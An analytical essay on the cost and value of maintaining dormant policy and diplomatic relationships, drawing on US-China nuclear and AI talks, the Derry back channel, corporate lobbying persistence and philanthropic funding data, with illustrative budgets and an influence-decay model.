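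This looks like a good result for a first meeting, since the first rounds in the 2000s produced mostly prepared statements. It is hard to tell how candid the Chinese delegates were. China has said since 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, so any Chinese delegate could have given the same assurance without knowing or trusting the Americans. The reason these delegates gave went further than the official doctrine, and may be better evidence that the old habit of explaining positions had survived.

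When the talks resumed, they were smaller and carried less official weight. At their largest, the Beijing meetings had drawn more than 80 people, including serving generals and ambassadors. Chinese participants had told the Americans that the military would return when the talks resumed, but former officers came to Shanghai instead. The organisers had kept enough of the relationship for experts to hold a serious conversation, but not enough for serving officials to be there to listen.

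The American and Chinese governments discussed arms control in November 2023 for the first time in years, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shanghai meeting took place between those dates, and nothing suggests that it made the official talks more durable.

### Geneva in 2024, New York in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold them. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement.

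The United States and China did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office, though Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The leaders of the American delegation left their posts when Trump returned to office in January 2025. One of them, Chhabra, went on to run national security policy at Anthropic. He still knew what the Chinese had said in Geneva, but he no longer spoke for the government.

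Talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months after Geneva, as part of a meeting about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. None of the three had led the talks in Geneva. Responsibility had also moved from the National Security Council to the Treasury, and from China's foreign ministry to its trade officials.

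The Chinese government treated this as a new beginning. The commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That description is accurate but omits the Geneva talks. The foreign ministry kept some role, at least in public. A week later, its spokesman said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

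By comparison, two allies, the United States and the European Union, resumed their regular dialogue on China in December 2026 after a gap of more than two years, about as long as the one between Geneva and New York. Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل* reports that they called it the eighth meeting. Both sides still had a diplomatic office responsible for the series, so a new American administration could continue the numbering and, presumably, use the existing files. Geneva had produced only one meeting, so the next administration had little to continue.

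The AI talks did inherit a working schedule and a habit of meeting, but from the trade talks. Bessent's and He's teams were already in their eighth round of economic consultations, and adding AI to their agenda was much easier than appointing two new delegations. But this also means that a trade dispute could end the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes how, in the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. If China wanted to show its anger, it could easily suspend the AI dialogue.

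### What the restart produced

Five days after the New York meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a way to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Trump was still reluctant to accept new restrictions on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

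The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons. It is also less firm, because no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

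A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date both sides confirmed for the next round. This does not prove that the meeting took place, because planned sessions can fall through, as the Beijing nuclear rounds of 2018 and 2019 show. The September round is therefore the only one with a result to judge, an agreement to build a channel and meet again.

The channel was still largely a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what kind of incident should trigger an alert, or what the other side should do on receiving one. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the gap it describes is important. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Washington would first have to decide whether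 the incident warranted an alert, and then find out whom to contact.

The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The different names may be harmless, since each side knows what the other means. But the nuclear experts needed years to agree on what words like "deterrence" meant, and "incident" and "control" could easily cause the same trouble. If the Geneva delegations made any progress on definitions, it would have been worth recording for their successors.

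### A back channel in Derry

Brendan Duddy, who owned fish-and-chip shops in Derry, carried messages between the British government and the leaders of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) from the 1970s to the 1990s. *Deniable Contact* (2021), by Niall Ó Dochartaigh, a political scientist at the University of Galway, reconstructs the channel's history from Duddy's papers and interviews with participants. British ministers said in public that they would not negotiate with terrorists, so the channel was useful only if they could deny that it existed.

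Duddy's main British contact was Michael Oatley, an intelligence officer who arrived in Northern Ireland in 1973. Their work contributed to an IRA truce in February 1975, and British officials met republican leaders in Duddy's house during the truce. It had broken down by early 1976. Each side believed the other had misled it, and the British closed the talks. Oatley had already moved to other work.

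The channel then went almost five years without serious use. In December 1980, republican prisoners were on hunger strike and one was close to death. Duddy telephoned Oatley, who within days obtained a document setting out what the government would allow and flew to Belfast with it. The strike ended just before the document reached the prison, so the channel can't be credited with ending it, but nobody had to establish who Duddy was or whether he could be trusted.

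A second hunger strike began the following March. In July 1981 Duddy was again passing messages between republicans and the British government by telephone, sometimes through the night. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, approved some of the texts herself. The channel was open and both sides used it, but they wanted different things. They did not reach agreement, and six more prisoners died.

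After that, the channel was mostly quiet for about nine years. Around New Year 1991, shortly before he retired, Oatley met the republican leader Martin McGuinness through Duddy. Duddy knew McGuinness from years earlier, when McGuinness was a young man delivering beefburgers to his shop. A new British intelligence officer replaced Oatley, and the exchanges continued until newspapers exposed them in November 1993. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994.

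During these silences the channel had no office, budget or schedule, and the British side changed its officials. The channel lasted through one intermediary, Duddy, who stayed in the same town, and his relationship with one officer who would still take his call. Keeping a channel open this way costs almost nothing but depends completely on two people. It worked partly by luck, because Duddy could have died or moved away at any time in those 20 years, and no one could have picked a replacement from a list.

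The channel was also damaged in its last phase. In early 1993 the British government received a message, supposedly from McGuinness, saying that the conflict was over and asking for advice on ending it. McGuinness denied sending it. Republicans lost confidence in the intermediaries, and Duddy's role ended that year. An intermediary whom both sides have trusted for decades can make a misunderstanding develop faster, because neither side checks his messages as carefully as it would a stranger's.

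The case applies only partly to AI governance. Governments discussing AI incidents have no reason to deny that they are talking, and engineers would be more useful than a discreet businessman in a dispute about a model's behaviour. The closest equivalent may be a researcher whom officials in both countries have known for years and who can ask privately whether an alarming event was an accident.

### Telephones that ring in an empty room

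A channel can also be useless when the equipment works but nobody answers. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines between the two countries, the phones had rung for hours in an empty room.

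On 4 February 2023, the US shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and Beijing refused. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That reply suggests that the two governments disagreed about the purpose of such calls, which Washington wanted because relations were bad and Beijing treated as something to grant when they were better.

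An officer who answers the phone in a crisis may not be allowed to say anything. If only the top leadership can approve a response, the officer gains nothing by answering before it has decided. Naming a contact is therefore not enough unless that person also has authority to talk.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the equipment works 99% of the time, someone is on duty 95% of the time, and the other government is willing to talk in 30% of crises. If these are independent, a call succeeds 28% of the time. Perfect equipment would raise that by less than half a percentage point, while doubling the share of crises in which the other government is willing to talk would raise it to 56%.

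Operators at each end of the link between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, sent test messages every hour. This kept the equipment in order and showed immediately if nobody was there. It also made answering routine, with no political meaning. The US and China could similarly exchange short weekly reports on minor incidents over an AI alert line. That might help staff to answer promptly, though it wouldn't oblige either president to approve a useful reply.

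### Is political will enough?

A sceptic could say that maintaining these relationships makes no difference, because whether leaders talk depends on whether they want to, however much goodwill has been preserved. Trump came close to this view in Shenzhen, when he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

The claim that channels restart when leaders want to talk can become true by definition. If the only evidence that leaders wanted to talk is that they talked, every restart confirms the claim. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders wanted, or a case in which their wishes changed while the channel stayed the same.

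The military calls come close to meeting that condition. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore contact between their armed forces, and the two countries' most senior officers spoke by video within about five weeks. The telephones and cables had been there throughout. The calls resumed because the leaders now permitted them, as the sceptic would expect.

The nuclear dialogue also supports this. In 2013, after Xi met President Obama at Sunnylands in California, many Chinese participants told the Americans that they would recommend official talks. They were well placed and had known their counterparts for years, but Beijing still refused. Yao attributes the dialogue's best period, from 2009, mainly to the political change that Obama's election brought. Santoro, who has spent much of his career running such meetings, concedes that long acquaintance between American and Russian experts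 neither prevented nor limited the collapse of their countries' relations.

The AI dialogue is the sceptic's strongest evidence, because it restarted with new leaders on both sides and no working channel of its own. But restarting that way left some work undone, as a comparison with the other restarts shows.

| Restart | Time since last serious contact | Who carried over | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
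| Duddy channel, December 1980 | Nearly 5 years | Duddy and Oatley | A government document within days |
| Duddy channel, 1990–91 | About 9 years | Duddy and Oatley | A meeting with McGuinness |
| US-China nuclear experts, March 2024 | About 3.5 years | The American organiser | An explained assurance about Taiwan |
| US-China AI talks, September 2026 | 28 months | None of the delegation leaders | A plan for an alert line and another round |

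Where participants carried over from before the break, the first contact dealt with the substance of a dispute, while in the AI talks, whose leading officials were all new to the subject, it dealt with arrangements. Four restarts can't prove that familiar people made the difference, because the cases also differed in other ways. A government responding to a hunger strike has a deadline that trade negotiators don't, and experts can discuss Taiwan more freely than ministers can. But the pattern is what one would expect if political will decides whether talks happen and preserved relationships affect how soon they become useful.

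That distinction matters because political will does not last either. Suppose that periods in which two leaders want to cooperate end at a constant rate and last two years on average. The Geneva talks took six months to arrange from almost nothing, and such a period has a 78% chance of lasting that long. The nuclear experts took about four years to start speaking frankly, and the chance of a period lasting that long is only 14%. If preserved relationships cut those four years to one, the chance that the period lasts long enough rises to 61%. The two-year average and the three-year reduction are both guesses. If monthly meetings could build the same trust in under a year without preserved relationships, most of the advantage would disappear.

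Two presidents who want their officials to meet can arrange it within months, so a funder gains little by paying to keep a delegation together just for a first meeting. There is much more reason to pay to preserve shared definitions, judgement about when the other side is bluffing, and the kind of trust that lets an official admit a mistake, because an order from a president doesn't create them.

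The Derry case raises a different objection, that a surviving channel can help create the will to talk, which the sceptic treats as coming first. Oatley reportedly met McGuinness on his own initiative, and what he learned about republican thinking then reached people who could act on it. British ministers who knew they could reply discreetly had a reason to consider doing so.

Historians would have written much less about the IRA back channel if the IRA had gone on fighting, so the case probably overstates how well back channels work. The Chinese experts whose recommendation failed in 2013 were at least as well connected. Channels seem to have a real but unreliable influence on their leaders, and a funder should hesitate to count on it.

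A dialogue that relies only on leaders is also vulnerable when one of them leaves. Trump has about two years left in office, and the AI dialogue has so far depended heavily on his rapport with Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt the truce between the two countries will last even that long. If the dialogue stops again, the next American to lead it may never have met He Lifeng. A shared list of what counts as an incident, and a few technical staff on each side who know each other, would give that person somewhere to start.

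## What upkeep consists of and what it costs

A shared list of AI incidents will help the next American delegation only if somebody has kept it up to date and still knows the Chinese engineer who helped write it. Most upkeep is small, repetitive work like this. It costs a fraction of a salary within one country but can cost several hundred thousand dollars a year between two, and some of the largest costs never appear in a budget.

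### The tasks

Regular conversations prevent disuse. At the institute with 20 contacts in government, for example, the analyst has coffee with the senator's aide every three months, whether or not either of them wants anything. Small services, such as a short note on a new testing standard, also prevent disuse and take less of the aide's time. They can limit context loss too if the analyst chooses subjects relevant to a contact's new job.

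When an aide leaves, the analyst loses less if the aide introduces them to a successor or if they already know someone else in the office. The introduction is easiest to get in the aide's last two weeks, when the aide is handing over work anyway, so the analyst needs to hear about the move in time. The second contact can arrange the introduction if the aide forgets. Neither helps much when the senator loses the seat and the office closes.

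Written records help when the institute's own analysts leave. An analyst who moves to an AI company takes along what they know about each official, such as what the official objected to last time and whether they hate phone calls. If analysts and officials both stay in their jobs for three years on average, their exit rates add, and the half-life of a working pair is about one year, instead of the 2.1 years it would be if only officials left. With good notes, the official doesn't have to explain everything again to a new analyst, though the notes don't transfer trust.

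The table estimates the work involved, using invented workloads. With an average stay of three years, about seven of the 20 officials move each year.

| Task | Loss it addresses | Assumed workload | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular conversations | Disuse | 20 contacts, 4 times a year, 3 hours each | 240 |
| Useful notes | Disuse, some context loss | 6 notes, 20 hours each | 120 |
| Introductions to successors | Departure of the contact | 7 introductions, 6 hours each | 42 |
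| Second contacts | Departure of the contact | 10 people, twice a year, 3 hours each | 60 |
| Records | Departure of the institute's own staff | 15 minutes after each of 100 conversations, plus a yearly check of 15 hours | 40 |

The total is about 500 hours, or 28% of an 1,800-hour working year. The *2025 Impact Report* (2025) from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, lists a $150,000 grant to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for a government placement on AI and biosecurity. If a policy analyst costs the same for a year, including overheads, upkeep costs roughly $42,000, or $2,100 per contact.

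Companies that lobby spend much more. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) studied large American companies from 1998 to 2006. The median company that lobbied spent $164,000 a year and the average was $475,000, both in 1998 dollars. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then. These sums also paid for campaigns on pending bills, so they are closer to the cost of a full lobbying operation than to that of staying in touch.

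### What funders have paid for dialogues

Talks between countries cost more because delegates have to fly and each side needs its own organiser. According to Roberts, the Pentagon spent about $5 million over 15 years on the nuclear dialogue in Beijing and Hawaii, or $227,000 a meeting.

Private foundations paid for similar talks. Three Hewlett Foundation grant records, from 2008 (*Stanford University*), 2011 and 2014, cover a series of talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts. The foundation also supported the Chinese host (*The China Institute of International Studies*, 2012). The Ford Foundation (2010) paid for a year of talks on security and defence, and for a book of the papers.

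| Dialogue | Funder | Sum | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear talks in Beijing and Hawaii, 2004–2019 | Pentagon | about $5 million | $333,000 |
| Stanford's nuclear talks, from 2008 | Hewlett | $600,000 for 24 months | $300,000 |
| Stanford's nuclear talks, from 2011 | Hewlett | $199,697 for 24 months | $100,000 |
| Stanford's nuclear talks, from 2014 | Hewlett | $199,806 for 12 months | $200,000 |
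| Chinese host of the Stanford talks, from 2012 | Hewlett | $100,000 for 16 months | $75,000 |
| US-China security talks, from 2010 | Ford | $70,000 for 12 months | $70,000 |

These figures are not adjusted for later inflation. Yearly funding for the Stanford talks varied threefold, so a single grant is a poor guide to what a dialogue costs.

AI dialogues cost similar amounts. In 2025, Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to INHR, an organisation that runs unofficial US-China talks, for discussions of advanced AI and its effect on biological risks. It gave $250,000 to the Center for a New American Security for a dialogue on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its six grants for diplomatic channels that year totalled $930,000, a little over half of what the fund gave away.

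Most of these grants pay for a particular set of meetings. General support is better suited to upkeep because the recipient can also spend it between meetings, when someone still has to answer emails from Beijing. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Pacific Forum International* lists five grants since 2018 to Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that helped run the nuclear dialogue. The first three funded named projects, but the 2022 and 2024 grants each provided 24 months of general support.

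A few funders also pay explicitly for upkeep. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists a $350,000 grant to the National Academy of Sciences for unofficial talks with Russian experts. One stated purpose is "sustaining relationships essential for crisis management".

### A budget for a small dialogue

Suppose an American organiser and a Chinese partner hold a two-day meeting on AI incidents in each country every year. Six American delegates and two American staff attend each meeting. That is about as many delegates as went to the 2024 nuclear talks in Shanghai, which The Express Tribune reported. The Chinese partner pays for its own team from a separate grant, and delegates receive no fees.

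| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American organiser, half-time | $75,000 | Assumed, at $150,000 for a full-time year |
| Assistant, quarter-time | $20,000 | Assumed, at $80,000 for a full-time year |
| Flights to China for eight people | $24,000 | Assumed, at $3,000 each |
| Hotels and meals for eight people, four nights per meeting | $19,200 | Assumed, at $300 a night |
| Room, interpreters and dinners at the American meeting | $15,000 | Assumed |
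| Chinese partner's costs | $75,000 | Hewlett's grant to the Chinese host, per year |
| Briefings for officials afterwards | $50,000 | Founders Pledge's 2025 grant for briefings on US-China AI talks |
| Overheads, 10% of the American items | $20,300 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$298,500** | |

The briefings matter because a frank conversation in Shanghai has little effect if nobody in either government hears about it. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* recommends against funding talks that have no link to official policymaking. A funder might still want to drop the briefings, because the total would then be about $244,000, close to the recent grants.

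Travel is a small part of the cost. Cancelling the meeting in China but keeping the organiser and the Chinese partner would save only about $37,000 including overheads, or an eighth of the total. A funder who wants a much cheaper dialogue in idle years therefore has to cut staff, who are the people most likely to remember what the other side said.

Organisers can get more out of each trip by adding other meetings, because the flight and hotel room cost the same however many people a participant meets that week. After one security dialogue, NCUSCR, an American non-profit that works on relations with China, took the participants to see senior officials in Beijing, including an executive vice foreign minister.

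### Costs that no budget shows

The delegates in this budget are unpaid. If each meeting takes two days of talks, two of travel and two of preparation, six Americans attending two meetings a year give up 72 working days. At $1,000 a day, that time is worth $72,000, almost as much as the organiser's pay. It may be worth more in AI, because few people understand both how to test a model and how governments negotiate, and those who do could be invited to every dialogue on the subject.

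Maintaining these relationships can also lead analysts to soften criticism or never publish it. An analyst with a meeting at a ministry next month may put off a paper on the failings of its testing programme, and then put it off again. This is hard to measure because nobody outside the institute knows the paper exists.

The nuclear dialogue may be an example. Yao, the retired Chinese general, writes in Roberts' collection that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was authentic, although they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. She counts this as a gain in understanding, and it may well have been one. But the Americans could instead have dropped the subject out of politeness, and she would have had trouble telling the difference. A funder could reduce the problem by supporting critics and organisers at separate institutions,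 so that the author of a harsh report doesn't lose a seat at the talks.

Meetings can also become a ritual. Roberts recalls that in the early rounds of the nuclear dialogue, the Chinese and others recited positions that everyone in the room already knew. In the dialogue's last phase, progress slowed partly because the group kept returning to basic topics to bring new people up to speed. This is hard to avoid, because a dialogue needs newcomers to continue after its founders retire, and each newcomer makes the next meeting more repetitive for everyone else.

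Participants may also face personal consequences. Yao reports that US visas became harder to get as relations worsened, that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports, and that this made them less keen to come. American delegates can expect publicity like the Washington Free Beacon's *Secret Talks with Chi-Coms*, in which the conservative site quoted an unnamed defence official who thought the talks showed naivety about Chinese espionage. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably decide that two days of useful conversation aren't worth the risk of a security investigation.

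Some of the suspicion has a basis. Founders Pledge warns that either side can use unofficial talks to collect intelligence or spread false claims, for instance by exaggerating what its weapons can do. It advises organisers to brief and debrief delegates, ask for evidence and keep governments informed. Following this sensible advice adds to the days of unpaid work.

Finally, good staff may leave because nothing is happening. Suppose the institute's analysts stay for two years instead of three because they are tired of meeting contacts who can't do anything. The half-life of a working pair then falls from about twelve months to ten. These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is worrying because people who joined to change policy are probably the least patient with years of upkeep. Giving them a second project that they can finish may keep them longer, though it would take some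 of their time.

Funders lose patience too, as the Pentagon did when the nuclear dialogue led to no official talks. A funder who judges upkeep by agreements reached will see it as a failure in every year when no agreement is possible.

### Why companies keep lobbying

Stopping upkeep can also mean having to start the relationship again later. Companies that lobby face this choice every year, and most continue. Kerr and colleagues followed 3,260 listed companies and found that only 10% ever lobbied, but a company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next.

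Kerr and colleagues attribute much of this persistence to barriers to entry. A company that starts lobbying has to find and hire the right people, teach them its business, choose an agenda, find out what allies and opponents want, and work out which politicians to approach. Lobbying may also get more effective with experience.

In a simplified version of their model, let *F* be the cost of entry and *B* the benefit a company expects from lobbying this year, including the value of not having to pay *F* again later. A company that isn't lobbying starts only if *B* is at least *F*. One that already lobbies continues as long as *B* is at least zero. When *B* lies between zero and *F*, two otherwise identical companies will behave differently if only one has already paid to enter.

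A large drug company may have something to lobby about every year, so the 92% figure alone doesn't prove this. Kerr and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between companies and for changes in size and research spending. Lobbying in one year still raised the chance of lobbying the next by 44 to 88 percentage points, depending on the method. The lowest estimate comes from a method known to be biased downward.

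They also used the 2004 drop in the yearly limit on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers. Congress had temporarily raised the limit to 195,000, and it fell to 65,000 when the increase expired. Earlier legislation had set the expiry date, so a sudden rise in lobbying can't explain the timing.

Among 171 companies with many patents, the researchers looked at the fifth that applied for the most visas. Of those that had already lobbied on some subject in 2001–2003, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 28% in those years to 48% in 2004–2006. None of those that had not lobbied began lobbying on skilled immigration. There were probably only a handful of these companies, since a fifth of 171 is about 34 and most of the 171 already lobbied. But in the full sample of 3,260, only Nike began lobbying on skilled immigration after three years without lobbying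 on anything.

Companies that already lobbied could easily change subject. About 60% of those that lobbied in two consecutive years changed the set of issues they reported. This suggests that an AI policy group can maintain its relationships more cheaply in years when a general AI law is impossible by working on a smaller issue that is making progress, such as government purchasing of AI. The group can then keep its staff and its habit of visiting offices until a general law becomes possible again.

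The advantage of past lobbying seems to disappear quickly. In one of the study's fuller estimates, having lobbied last year raised a company's chance of lobbying now by 87 percentage points. The gain was 35 points for a company that last lobbied two years ago, or 16 in another version of the estimate. After three years it was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

That looks much worse than the experience of the executives who called old colleagues after three years of silence. The two findings are compatible if personal trust outlasts an organisation's capacity to use it. A lobbyist may still like the company after it has cancelled the contract and given the budget to another department. Some of the companies had probably also stopped lobbying because they no longer needed anything from Congress, and the controls may not fully account for that.

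Kerr and colleagues could not put a dollar figure on entry costs. New entrants that kept lobbying spent a median of $74,000 at first and about $200,000 later, so building a full operation evidently took time. Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Security and Technology $140,000 to plan possible US-China talks on highly advanced AI, which gives a rough idea of the entry cost for AI dialogues. That grant, for planning alone, is nearly half the yearly cost of the small dialogue budgeted above.

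Restarting the US-China nuclear talks cost much less than continuing them would have, though the resumed talks carried less official weight. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* describes a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum to resume them. Continuing the talks at the Pentagon's old rate would have cost about $1.6 million between the last meeting, in Hawaii in June 2019, and the Shanghai meeting in March 2024.

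### After MacArthur left the nuclear field

When a large funder leaves, many relationships lose support at once. Over four decades, the MacArthur Foundation made nearly 2,000 grants in the nuclear field, worth roughly $550 million, according to its own *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that the foundation's board no longer thought it realistic to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate existing stocks by 2025.

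MacArthur left gradually. It set aside $30 million for a last programme, which it called a capstone, and made its final grants in 2022. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the programme's aims included supporting key organisations while they looked for other money and helping to sustain diplomatic dialogues.

Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private funders had been giving about $47 million a year to nuclear security, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give around $10 million a year. She therefore expected annual funding to fall by only $5 million, to about $42 million, once MacArthur's last grants ran out.

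But she thought those totals were misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other large funders. If a new funder supports different groups, the field's income can recover while the old groups lose their staff and those people's contacts in government. Toma predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and possibly irreversible loss of expertise. She has long experience in nuclear philanthropy, but this was a forecast, and one of her open questions was which organisations would close or shrink. Two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were already about to merge.

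Toma also thought that some organisations ought to close. A funder may keep a favourite group on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of habit or friendship, giving it enough to survive but too little to do its work well. Upkeep can turn into this without anyone intending it. The 28% of an analyst's time in the earlier estimate is useful only if the rest of the institute can still write a bill when there is a chance to pass one.

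MacArthur's departure continued an older decline. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. At a constant rate of decline, that is a half-life of 6.3 years. An organisation that depends on one foundation can therefore lose that relationship too, and its friends in government can't replace the income.

In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York and several other funders founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) puts the launch funding at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. If the total were also spread over two years, it would almost exactly fill the gap Toma had forecast. But Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge already funded nuclear work, so some of this money might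 have reached the field anyway.

The members share applications and can match each other's grants, but each decides for itself what to support. This makes it easier to fund projects too large for one member. A group that loses one member's support may still get a grant from another, although all the members read the same proposals and may develop the same tastes.

The consortium made its first awards in January 2026, more than three years after MacArthur's final grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications and 12 winners, who shared $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising proposals alone requested more than $68 million, so the awards equaled about 8% of that amount.

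Competitions like this also take up applicants' time. If each application took 40 hours, the applicants together spent about 20,000 hours, or 11 working years. At the analyst's salary used earlier, that time is worth $1.7 million, nearly a third of the money awarded. Some applicants could presumably reuse their proposals elsewhere, but a small institute that spends a week on an application with a 1 in 40 chance of success has one week less to keep up with its contacts.

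Only two of the 12 winning projects have titles that describe dialogues or crisis channels. The Council on Strategic Risks received $487,000 for a three-part dialogue on nuclear weapons in space, and Inter Mediate, which arranges confidential diplomacy, received $440,000. Together they got 17% of the money, and much of the rest went to research and modelling. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks* describes the second round, in 2026, as seeking "innovative, action-oriented projects" at $50,000 to $1 million each. The ninth meeting of an existing series, with mostly the same people, would be hard to describe that way.

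## How funders can weigh upkeep against new building

Whether a funder should pay for the ninth meeting of an old dialogue or the first meeting of a new one depends on how fast the old relationship loses value, what it would cost to replace, and how soon anyone is likely to need it. AI governance lacks good measurements of these, but fairly simple arithmetic shows which guesses matter most.

### A model in which influence fades

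Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly funders should spend their money to improve the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, turns out well. In their model, a single funder controls all the money and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Influence means the degree of control over the development of AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. The stock of influence, I, changes at the rate

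dI/dt = x^η · I^α · c − λI.

Here x is yearly spending on influence. The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. The exponent α (alpha) sets how much existing influence helps in winning more, as when a trusted institute gets invitations that a newcomer doesn't. The factor c is the influence that a given sum buys, which falls as more groups compete for the same people's attention. The last term is depreciation, where λ (lambda) plays the same role as δ in the earlier half-life formula.

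| Input | Best guess | 90% interval | What the best guess means |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Doubling spending adds 15% to the yearly gain |
| α | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 | Doubling influence makes the same spending 23% more productive |
| λ | 0.25 | 0.15 to 3 | Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years |

Cook also guessed that c had fallen from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and would eventually reach 0.02, when influence would cost 50 times as much as in 2015.

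The interval for λ allows half-lives from about 12 weeks to 4.6 years. Depending on the true value, a funder could skip a year of upkeep or hardly even a season. The estimates are Cook's alone, and he wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

He expected influence to fade through two kinds of context loss: the AI companies that listened to his community might fall behind, and the number of companies might grow. If contacts also leave their posts at the rate of 0.33 a year used earlier, the total rate of loss is 0.58 a year and the half-life is only 1.2 years. But the model also counts laws as influence, and a law isn't lost when a contact changes jobs.

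There seems to be no later estimate of λ for influence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related process, in which safety knowledge loses value as AI systems advance rather than as years pass. In one illustration, half the knowledge survives each unit gain in capability. Contacts may lose relevance in the same way, perhaps because an official who understands chatbots has no say over AI agents. If so, the half-life of contacts in years will shrink whenever AI progress speeds up.

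### The cost of standing still

Cook and Corlouer's equation gives the spending that would keep influence constant. Setting dI/dt to zero means that the yearly gain, x^η · I^α · c, has to equal the yearly loss, λI. Solving for x gives

x = ((λ/c) · I^(1−α))^(1/η).

With Cook's guesses, the spending needed to keep influence (x) is proportional to influence (I) raised to the power 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. A community with twice the influence would therefore have to spend 2^3.5, or about 11, times as much to keep it.

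That sounds like a strong argument against having many relationships, but it depends heavily on η.

| η | Cost of holding twice the influence | Cost of holding the same influence if c halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 times as much | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 | 11 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times as much | 4 times as much |

The guess for α matters too. If α is at the top of its interval, holding twice as much influence costs no more, because existing influence makes new influence cheaper as fast as the losses grow. Funders also can't use the formula to set a budget, because changing λ from 0.15 to 3 multiplies the result by 3.2 million.

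Cook chose a low η because spending on influence ranges from about $100,000 a year for one community organiser to perhaps $100 million a year for investing in AI companies to sway their decisions. Diminishing returns across that range are a poor guide to an institute that meets 20 officials for coffee. Meeting 40 similar officials would take roughly twice the hours, so the right multiple for a single institute is probably closer to 2 than to 11.

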